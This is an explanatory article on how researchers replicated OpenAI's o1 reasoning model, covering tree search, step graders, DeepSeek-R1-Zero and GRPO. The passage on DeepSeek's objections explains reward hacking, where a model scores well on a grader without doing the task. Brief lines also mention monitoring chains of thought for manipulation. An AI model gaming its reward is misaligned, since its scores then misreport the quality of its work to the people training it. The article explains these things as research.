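# The rapid replication of reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and the open research projects

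## What a reasoning model is and what OpenAI disclosed about o1

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is intermediate text in which the model works through the problem, including its trial calculations, checks and failed attempts. OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, was the first such model to reach a wide public. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the announcement, reported high scores in mathematics, programming and science but gave very little information about how to obtain them.

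Within about four months, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China and Google in the United States had comparable systems anyway. DeepSeek also published its method and let anyone download its model, R1. By early 2025, small teams were building partial copies from a few thousand training examples, and in some cases from only one thousand.

### How developers make a language model

A developer first pretrains the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does nothing else. Given an exam question, it may write a second question instead of an answer.

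Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to answer questions. The developer collects questions with good answers and continues the same next-token training on them until the model imitates the answers. This is quick, but the examples limit what the model can learn. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that answers written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them, so a model that copies the answers gets no practice at either.

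In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, the model writes its own answers. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For years the reward came mostly from a second model trained on human judgements about which of two answers was better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train large reasoning models, and as especially effective for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

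These stages differ greatly in cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days, and everything afterwards took nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. No such record exists for OpenAI's early reasoning models, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks they most likely needed under 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built on. If that is right, a company that already had a strong base model when o1 was announced had already paid for most of the training a reasoning model needs.

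### What the chain of thought adds

By 2024, users had known for two years that the words "Let's think step by step" make an ordinary model write out its steps and score better. Reinforcement learning goes further by reinforcing whatever steps led to good answers, which changes the kind of steps the model tends to write. A language model spends roughly the same amount of computation on every token, so a longer text means more computation on the problem, and the model can use the text so far as scratch paper.

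One of the samples that OpenAI published shows the difference. The puzzle gives a line of gibberish, "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx", states that it means "Think step by step", and asks for the translation of a second line. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, split the second line at its spaces and then asked the user for more decoding rules. The early version of o1 noted that each coded word is twice as long as the plain one, so two letters must stand for one. It then tried arithmetic on the first pair, o and y, the 15th and 25th letters, which should yield T, the 20th. The sum is 40 and the difference is 10, so neither worked, and taking the remainder after dividing by 26 also failed. The average is 20. The model checked the averaging rule against the rest of the example and applied it to the new line. Near the end it miscounted the last word as 22 letters, found that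 the pairs did not match that count, numbered the letters one at a time and got 20. The decoded message is "There are three R's in strawberry".

OpenAI chose the samples, so they show what the chains look like but not how often they succeed. They also show a drawback, which is that the chains are long. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, a newsletter piece from the same month, describes a simple query on which o1 used 225 tokens where an ordinary model would need 10 or 12. Ettinger and colleagues trained separate "Instruct" versions of Olmo 3 without any thinking text because fast, short replies are more useful in everyday chat.

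### Scores and benchmarks

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The usual measure is therefore pass@1, the average accuracy of single attempts. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers use it with large k to test which problems a model can solve at all.

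In majority voting, the tester samples many answers to a question and submits the most common one; "cons@64" means a vote among 64. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over dozens of different wrong answers. Its pass@1 on that problem is 40%, but the right answer will win nearly every vote. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), voting alone raised the score of Minerva, an earlier Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard problem set, with the gains stopping before 100 samples. Voting doesn't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. On the biology questions in one of OpenAI's tests, voting slightly lowered o1's score, from 69.2% to 68.4%.

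Seven benchmarks recur in the replication work.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| AIME | Solve contest problems for the strongest American high-school mathematicians; every answer is a whole number |
| MATH-500 | Solve 500 problems from MATH, an easier collection of high-school competition mathematics |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level |
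| Codeforces | Write programs for the contests of the website of that name; the result is a chess-style rating or a percentile among human entrants |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve dated programming-contest problems, so that testers can choose ones newer than the model's training data |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in public software projects; the repair must pass the project's tests |
| SimpleQA | Answer some four thousand short factual questions, a test of recall more than of reasoning |

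Much of the argument about who caught up with whom rests on AIME, which is a small test. The two 2024 exams have 30 questions in total, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. SimpleQA is a useful contrast because it tests factual recall, and a long chain of thought helps little with a fact that the model never stored. In the system card (a safety report) that OpenAI (2024) issued on launch day, the early o1 scored 42% on SimpleQA against 38% for GPT-4o, and the smaller o1-mini scored 7% against 9% for GPT-4o mini.

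### Open-weight and fully open models

Users could access o1 only through ChatGPT or OpenAI's paid programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight; its developers released the model and a long paper, but not the text used to train its base model. Some open-weight releases include less, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which came without its base model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage, the code, the logs and the intermediate versions of the model.

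The distinction matters for replication because researchers who improve an open-weight model by reinforcement learning cannot check whether its pretraining data already contained the test questions or close copies of them. Ettinger and colleagues give this as a reason for releasing their pretraining data, since leaked questions can make training with a worthless reward seem to work as well as training with a real one.

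### What OpenAI published in September 2024

OpenAI's main statement about method in the announcement was that it had used reinforcement learning on a large scale to train the model to make good use of its chain of thought, and that this training needed little data. OpenAI said that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. This ruled out the simple explanation that o1 was GPT-4o with a clever prompt.

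Two graphs accompanying the statement plot o1's pass@1 on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The first graph shows compute used for reinforcement learning, and the second shows compute used to answer questions. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. The graphs were arguably the most valuable part of the post to competitors because they gave a reason to spend money on reinforcement learning and to let models write at length, even without an explanation of how to do so.

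The scores set the target.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, pass@1 | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The publicly available model was o1-preview, an early version that scored 30 percentage points lower than the full o1 on AIME, so a claim to have "matched o1" could refer to either model. The claim that o1 ranks among the top 500 students in the United States is based on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which OpenAI reached by drawing 1,000 samples per problem and choosing among them with "a learned scoring function". With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1.

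OpenAI also published o1-preview's full chains of thought for eight sample problems, including the cipher, a crossword, a short script and a chemistry calculation. These showed outsiders how the model's reasoning read, with phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait a minute" and ideas it tried and abandoned, but eight transcripts are far too few to train a model on.

OpenAI's documentation for programmers gave more practical clues. The software developer Willison (2024) reviewed it on launch day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The chain of thought consists of "reasoning tokens", which customers pay for but cannot see. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a suitable prompt, from which rivals could tell roughly how long the chains could get. At the launch price of $60 per million output tokens, which Interconnects reported, that many tokens would cost about $1.50 for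 a single question.

### What OpenAI withheld

Apart from those eight samples, nobody outside OpenAI saw a raw chain of thought. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary instead. OpenAI's main argument for hiding the chains was safety. It hoped to monitor them for signs of manipulation, for example, which requires that the model be free to write them unaltered. The company therefore would not train the chains to be presentable, and it did not want to show users unpresentable text. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning, and it is hard to read it any other way, given how easily supervised fine-tuning copies a style. According to Interconnects, OpenAI sent cease-and-desist emails to users who tried to get the model to reveal the hidden text.

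OpenAI also did not disclose in the announcement whether it rewarded o1 for a correct final answer, for each sound step, or for something else. The system card briefly mentions a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this stage covers politeness and safety and does not explain o1's mathematical ability. OpenAI did not name the training algorithm or explain whether o1 explores several branches of reasoning while it answers or writes one text from start to finish.

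OpenAI said it trained o1 on public datasets (including "reasoning data and scientific literature"), material from commercial partners, and datasets it built in-house, but it did not disclose the amounts. It also did not describe the problems used for reinforcement learning or say how many there were. The text of the announcement does not include figures for compute or model size.

Later documents did not supply the missing details. The new system card released with the full o1 in December (OpenAI, 2024) opened with the same sentence about large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which covers the next generation of models, describes the training in similarly general terms.

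Outsiders made different guesses about how o1 worked. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that some observers believed o1 had learned from human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. *o1 a technical primer*, on the Alignment Forum, favoured the simplest account, in which the model runs no separate search procedure and reinforcement learning just makes it better at searching within its own text. Interconnects noted that an OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", which fits that account, but suspected a more complex design in which a single network proposes several candidates for each step, grades them itself and continues from the best. This suspicion had some basis, because OpenAI researchers had published work in 2023 on grading solutions step by step, and the learned scoring function behind the 13.9 on AIME showed that the company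 had some kind of grader. Interconnects concluded that an open copy of o1 would be harder to build than an open ChatGPT had been, and it listed good process reward models, the graders that score each step, near the top of the missing parts.

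## Attempts to reproduce o1 with tree search and step-by-step grading

Interconnects and others expected that a copy of o1 would need a process reward model (PRM) to grade each step of a solution. Many research groups paired the grader with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores branching continuations and favours those that lead to good outcomes. At least six projects built or proposed some version of this design between September 2024 and January 2025. DeepSeek also tried it, abandoned it, and explained why in the paper that introduced R1.

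### Why researchers suspected a search

The best clue to how o1 worked was the eight samples of its reasoning that OpenAI had published. In *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), Qin, Li and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured the samples' length and counted particular words. The mathematics sample was 18,751 tokens long and contained "Wait" 14 times, and the cipher sample contained "Alternatively" 21 times. Two doctoral students in mathematics then charted how o1's attempts, checks and corrections followed one another. Trying an idea, finding it wrong and going back looks much like exploring a tree, with the problem at the root and a possible next step at each branch. The team took this resemblance as its starting point.

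One precedent was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. It learned first from human games and then from reinforcement learning, and it used tree search to choose its moves. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *O1-CODER*, called o1 "clearly influenced by AlphaGo" and matched these three steps respectively to a language model's pretraining, later training and answering. OpenAI's graph of accuracy against the compute used to answer questions seemed to fit this comparison, since a wider search is an obvious way to use more compute on a question.

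Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, laid out a roadmap for reproducing o1. The developer first trains a model in habits such as splitting up a problem and checking its own work, then builds a way to score the model's attempts. A search uses the scores to find good solutions, and the model trains on them. Zeng and colleagues believed that o1 thinks by searching, because search keeps improving with more compute and had worked in AlphaGo. Those are reasons to expect search to work, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI had done. They also warned that a longer search can make answers worse, because the grader ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

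Much of what researchers needed for this approach was available before o1's release. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) had applied tree search to small language models in August, a month before o1. OpenAI had released PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. By October, *OpenR* (2024) offered an open software framework for copying o1's reasoning. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek had published a method that used neither tree search nor step-by-step grading, *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) still described o1's techniques as largely a mystery and included tree search in its proposals for an open counterpart.

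### How a guided search works

The developer first decides what counts as one step, for example a line of a solution. The model then writes several possible first steps, several possible second steps after each of those, and so on. With three continuations per step and ten levels, the last level of this tree alone has 3^10, or 59,049, steps. The simplest way to limit this growth is beam search, in which a grader scores all the new steps at each level and the program keeps only the best few. If it keeps two, the model writes about 60 steps in total.

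Beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped, whereas Monte Carlo tree search can. In each round, called a rollout, the program picks a promising point in the tree, has the model write a continuation there, scores the result, and passes the score back to the earlier steps on the path. It usually picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average score so far, n is the number of visits to that branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-Berry*, set c to 1.4. Suppose the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with an average score of 0.6 and 16 visits gets a value of 1.21, while one with a score of 0.4 and only 4 visits gets 1.61. The program therefore tries the second branch next, even though it looks worse, because it knows less about it.

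The search can improve the answer to a single question and also produce training data. Paths that reach the known answer become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The scores along all the paths, including failed ones, become training data for the grader. The search then runs again with the improved model and grader.

The grader is the hard part to build because it must be trained on labelled steps. People can label them, as they did for PRM800K, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. These labels are noisy because the model can make a mistake after a correct step or reach the right answer despite a wrong one.

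### Training on wrong turns

Qin and colleagues used a tree to write training examples that resembled o1's chains of thought. They called this "journey learning", in contrast with "shortcut learning", where the model sees only the correct path. They began by fine-tuning DeepSeekMath-7B, a small open-weight mathematics model, to write solutions in numbered lines, one step per line. Their first grader was Math-Shepherd, an open model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. It did poorly on difficult problems, so they replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini. On one test of step grading, o1-mini had an F1 score (which penalises both missed errors and false alarms) of 0.855, against 0.734 for Math-Shepherd.

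A program then walked through each tree and recorded its path. From a correct step, it could follow a wrong branch to a dead end and then return, keeping the grader's explanation of the error. The resulting drafts were disjointed and worked poorly as training data, so GPT-4o rewrote them as continuous reasoning that included the mistakes and corrections.

This produced only 327 examples. Qin and colleagues trained two versions of their model on them and, for comparison, trained the same versions on just the 327 correct paths from the same trees. On the 500-problem MATH test, the first version scored 47.0% with the long examples and 38.6% with the correct paths, while the second scored 42.8% and 34.8%. Further training on pairs of right and wrong answers added 0.2 points to the first version's higher score and 1.2 points to the second's.

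The gain is large for so few examples, but the experiment can't show that the wrong turns in the long examples caused it. Those examples also contained more text than the short ones, along with o1-mini's comments and GPT-4o's prose. The project did not reproduce the method independently either, because OpenAI's models did both the grading and the rewriting. The scores were far below o1-preview's 85.5% on MATH. For its second report, the group trained directly on text from o1.

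### Searching without a trained grader

Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2024), at Alibaba's international commerce division, tried to do without the grader in *Marco-o1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 60,266 examples, of which 10,000 came from a tree search. To score a branch, their program compared each token's probability with those of the five most likely candidates at that point, then averaged the results over the whole continuation. The score therefore measured the model's confidence in the branch's wording.

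How confident a solution sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In one of their examples, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The search applied the 150% to the purchase price and repairs together, giving a profit of $195,000 instead of $70,000. The output still described this figure as the result of "carefully analyzing the numbers and verifying through multiple approaches".

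The scores on MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems in several languages, were correspondingly erratic.

| Version | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no search | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| Search over whole steps | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Search over 64-token pieces | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| Search over 32-token pieces | 87.6% | 82.4% |

Search helped in both languages, but the best step size in English was the worst of the three in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues reported "significant randomness" and did not say which step size was best. Without search, the fine-tuned model solved 99.2% of the English problems at least once in 32 attempts, so search mostly helped it settle on answers it could already reach. They also tried a method that takes much less compute, appending "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch." to the model's reasoning.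 The model then solved about half of the difficult problems it had first got wrong, though they did not report how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

### Comparing whole solutions

In LLaMA-Berry, each point in the tree is a complete solution. To make a new one, the model critiques an existing solution and then rewrites it to address the critique. A separate grader model with 2 billion parameters judges which of two solutions is better, instead of giving each an absolute mark, and a program turns these judgments into a ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained the grader on about 7.8 million pairs drawn from PRM800K and another public dataset. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the solutions, without training it further.

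Llama alone solved 2 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The full system solved 5 with 8 rollouts and 8 with 16 rollouts. When Llama graded its own solutions, the search solved only 2, even with 16 rollouts. This is the clearest evidence from any of the projects that the quality of the grader limits how well a search performs.

The headline scores need careful interpretation, however. Zhang and colleagues reported 92.4% on GPQA Diamond with 16 rollouts, well above o1, from a model that scored 30.4% on its own. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 attempts will often include the right answer. One of the paper's definitions can be read as counting a problem as solved whenever that happens. The gain is much smaller when an ordinary vote chooses the answer. On MATH-500, with the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a vote among 16 solutions from the tree scored 39.6%, compared with 33.8% for a vote among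 128 independent attempts. The published 63.8% for the same setting came from the grader-based measure.

### A search for programming

The O1-CODER team at Beijing Jiaotong University wanted to build a full AlphaGo-style training loop for writing programs. One model would generate tests. A tree search would then find good chains of thought, with each step refining the pseudocode (an outline of the program in semi-formal language). The search results would train both the main model and a step grader. Reinforcement learning would then improve the main model using a mix of the grader's scores and the test results, and the improved model would run the search again.

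Zhang and colleagues published results for two components. After training, 89.2% of the generated tests agreed with a known correct program, up from 80.8% at an earlier stage. That is useful, but roughly one test in nine would still mark a correct program as wrong. The pseudocode had mixed effects. It lowered pass@1 in three of the four models they tried, including a drop from 59.8% to 50.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the final step succeeded more often when the earlier reasoning was sound. They left results for the whole loop to later versions of the report, so O1-CODER is better evidence of what people believed about o1 than of whether the design works.

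### rStar-Math

The strongest results came in January 2025, when *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a small model could match o1-preview in mathematics without learning from a stronger model. The design addressed the two main weaknesses of the earlier projects. Each step consists of an explanation and Python code, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes, and the system runs the code to check the step. The grader, called a process preference model, does not rely on exact scores for each step, which the noisy labels could not support.

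Guan and colleagues ran four rounds of search and training on 747,000 problems, which produced millions of solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, 4.5 points above o1-preview. The model also solved an average of 8 of the 15 problems on each AIME exam, or 53.3%, compared with o1-preview's average of 44.6% on the 2024 exams with one attempt per problem.

These figures describe the model together with its search and its grader, so each answer takes far more computation than one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. The base model already specialised in mathematics, where code can check many of the steps. The full o1 still scored higher on both tests. Even so, repeated rounds of search and training worked at a scale that a university group could consider.

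### Why DeepSeek gave up on both tools

DeepSeek released R1 less than two weeks after the rStar-Math paper appeared. In their paper, Guo and colleagues briefly described two "unsuccessful attempts", process reward models and tree search. Moonshot AI, which published its own reasoning model on the same day, had also built it without either method.

One objection to process reward models was that nobody can define a reasoning step in general. The other projects support this objection, since each divided reasoning into steps differently.

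| Project | One step in the search | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| O1 Replication Journey | A numbered line | Math-Shepherd, later o1-mini |
| Marco-o1 | A whole thought, or 64 or 32 tokens | The model's confidence in its own tokens |
| LLaMA-Berry | A rewritten solution | A model that compares pairs of solutions |
| O1-CODER | A refinement of the pseudocode | Whether the code compiles and passes generated tests |
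| rStar-Math | An explanation with Python code | A process preference model |

Math solutions that use code divide naturally into steps, but a long chain of thought with expressions of doubt, changes of direction and repeated calculations does not. A wrong step in such a chain may still be useful because it leads the model to find an error.

Guo and colleagues also found no reliable way to label the steps, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labeling would not scale to the amount of data they needed. Qin and colleagues had run into the same problem with Math-Shepherd and got around it by paying for o1-mini, but that was not a good solution for a company trying to build its own o1.

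The remaining objection was reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. A grader might learn to favor careful-sounding steps, and a model trained against it would then produce them whether or not they were right. The developer can retrain the grader, but that takes more compute and complicates the training. The danger is much smaller when a grader only chooses among finished answers, because the model isn't learning from the grader's choices. This explains how Guo and colleagues could find process reward models good at ranking answers but not worth using in large-scale reinforcement learning.

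DeepSeek's tree search failed for different reasons. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1,200 sequences of two moves. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of over 100,000, so there are more than 10 billion sequences of two tokens. Most of these are nonsense that the model would never write, and searching over whole steps avoids checking them individually. But there are still far too many sensible next steps to list, so a program can only sample a few. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but still not good.

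The search also needed a value model, which estimates how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. In Go, the value model improved as the program played, and better values led to better play. DeepSeek could not start this cycle because it could not train a value model to judge partial text accurately enough. As with the graders, it found that a value model trained in advance could improve answers at the time of use, but it could not get the language model to keep improving through its own searches.

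DeepSeek's account gives no scores, model sizes or compute budgets, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the company tried. Guo and colleagues said their failures did not prove that the methods could not work.

### Whether the approach was a dead end

Tree search with step-by-step grading was close to a dead end as a route to a general reasoning model in late 2024. None of the open projects matched the full o1, and the developers that came nearest to it published simpler methods. But the tools themselves could work, and rStar-Math got its repeated loop to work in the same month that DeepSeek reported failure. The two results are compatible because rStar-Math used small models on one subject, with steps that a computer could run, while DeepSeek wanted a method for a very large model and many kinds of problem.

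Learned checks also remain useful for picking an answer, especially when the model is weak. In *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, the tree search produced candidate solutions, and a second small model helped select one. On one test, this raised the weakest model's score from 27.2% with a majority vote to 63.9%, but added only 0.2 points to the strongest model's 90.4%.

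In November 2025, DeepSeek itself returned to training with a learned grader. Its *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addressed mathematical proofs, which a program cannot grade by comparing a final answer with a known one, because the reasoning itself has to be checked. DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in a proof and score it, then used those scores as the reward for a second model that writes proofs. Another check tested whether the faults the grader identified were real. As the proof-writer improved, DeepSeek spent more compute on labelling difficult new proofs and trained the grader on them, accepting the extra compute it had objected to ten months earlier. With a large amount of compute per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. The grader read whole proofs, so DeepSeek did not have to define a step, and the training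 did not rely on Monte Carlo tree search.

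## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone

Having set aside tree search and step-by-step grading, DeepSeek rewarded the model for reaching the right final answer, which is much easier to score. It used this form of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, the precursor to R1, without the supervised fine-tuning that normally comes first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, that they skipped this step because they expected human patterns of reasoning to limit what the model would try.

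DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The company had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, so "reinforcement learning alone" describes only the training that came after pretraining.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), wasn't new either. DeepSeek had introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before OpenAI announced o1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company had also used GRPO for its V2 and V3 models. The DeepSeekMath experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. It used about 144,000 questions, a learned reward model and answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and it raised the model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek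 kept the algorithm but used a far larger base model, replaced the reward model with a program, and raised the limit on answer length at least 32-fold.

### The questions and the template

Each training step uses 32 questions. DeepSeek's reasoning questions cover mathematics, programming, science and logic, and are in Chinese or English. The mathematics questions range from regional contests to international olympiads but exclude proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

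A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek put each question in a template that makes a solution the natural continuation. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. It specifies separate pairs of tags for the reasoning and the answer, and ends where the assistant's reply should begin. DeepSeek gave no advice on how to reason, such as telling the model to check its work, because it wanted to see which habits would develop in training.

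The model then writes 16 answers to each question. On a question of suitable difficulty, some will be right and others wrong.

### The rule-based reward

A program gives each answer two rewards, which count equally. The accuracy reward depends on the result. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the program compares it with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it runs the code against test cases, and for multiple-choice science questions, it checks the chosen option. The format reward depends only on whether the model put its reasoning between the right tags.

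Neither reward measures the quality of the reasoning. A solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets full marks, and so does a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. DeepSeek accepted this to avoid the risk of reward hacking with a learned grader. In R1-Zero's GRPO training, an ordinary program scored the model's attempts, and the only estimate was the average of the 16 scores. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) is therefore a little misleading when it describes GRPO as a technique in which the model scores its own attempts using estimates.

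### From rewards to advantages

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an answer did than the others to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / standard deviation of r₁ … r_G

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and G is the number of answers in the group, which is 16 for R1-Zero.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that all 16 follow the required format. The format reward then adds the same amount to every answer, so subtracting the mean cancels it. The remaining reward is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training will make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

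The size of the push depends on how many answers were right.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A single right answer to a hard question therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a single wrong answer to an easy one gets a large negative advantage. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the reward on that question, despite the computation used to generate 16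 answers.

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds by chance, so the choice of base model and questions is important. Before this training, DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt, which gave it successes to build on. On problems that hard, a much weaker model would have produced many groups of answers that all scored zero.

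### The GRPO objective

Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) × Σ ( min( ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × Dᵢ ) ]

The sum Σ runs over the G answers to a question, and two of the terms have formulas of their own:

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π_θ(oᵢ|q) − ln( π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π_θ(oᵢ|q) ) − 1

An expression such as π_θ(oᵢ|q) means the probability that a model, here π_θ, writes the answer oᵢ when given the question q.

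| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The parameters of the model in training |
| J(θ) | The objective, which training tries to increase |
| E | The average over training questions and the answers sampled for them |
| q, oᵢ | A question, and the i-th answer to it |
| G | The number of answers per question |
| π_θ | The model in its current state |
| π_old | The slightly earlier version of the model that wrote the answers |
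| π_ref | The reference model, a still earlier version from which the current one should not drift too far |
| ρᵢ | How many times as likely the answer is under the current model as under the old one |
| Aᵢ | The advantage of the answer |
| min | The smaller of two values |
| clip | A function that moves ρᵢ to the nearest limit when it falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε |
| ε | The width of that range |
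| Dᵢ | An estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current model has moved from the reference model |
| β | The weight of the penalty for moving away |

The old model appears in the formula because DeepSeek generated answers in bulk to save time. The model generated 8,192 answers at once, which were then split into 16 training batches of 512, with the parameters updated after each batch. For the first batch, the current and old models are identical, so every ρᵢ is 1. By the last batch, the model has been updated 15 times and is training on answers it might no longer generate. The clip limits how far these outdated answers can push an update.

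For example, suppose a right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and ε is 0.2. As training makes the answer more likely and ρᵢ rises from 1 to 1.2, the first part of the objective rises from 1.73 to 2.08. It stays at 2.08 above that point, so making the answer even more likely doesn't increase it. For a wrong answer, this part stops rising once ρᵢ has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone in the wrong direction. If a wrong answer has become 30% more likely, the minimum is the unclipped value, so training can still correct the error.

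DeepSeek's setting was much looser, at least for R1. Guo and colleagues give an ε of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning but no value for R1-Zero. At 10, the upper limit is an elevenfold increase in probability and the lower limit is −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, so the clip would act only in extreme cases. They found that a low ε stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one risked making training unstable.

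Their comment about tokens also suggests that the training code worked at a finer level than the formula. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two models' probabilities for each token, clips each ratio separately and averages over the tokens in the answer. Every token in an answer still receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a right answer as much as the step that solved the problem, and makes a good idea in a wrong answer less likely. This works only because the model trains on many answers. Useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so over many questions they are reinforced more than they are discouraged. Other researchers later proposed corrections to how GRPO averages over answer length and divides by the standard deviation.

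The last term, β × Dᵢ, is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Dᵢ is zero when the two models assign a token the same probability and positive otherwise. If training has doubled the token's probability, Dᵢ is 0.5 − ln 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty would be about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 1.73. The DeepSeekMath experiment had used a β of 0.04, forty times as large. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow sudden changes but did not keep the model close to its starting point.

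### Doing without a value model

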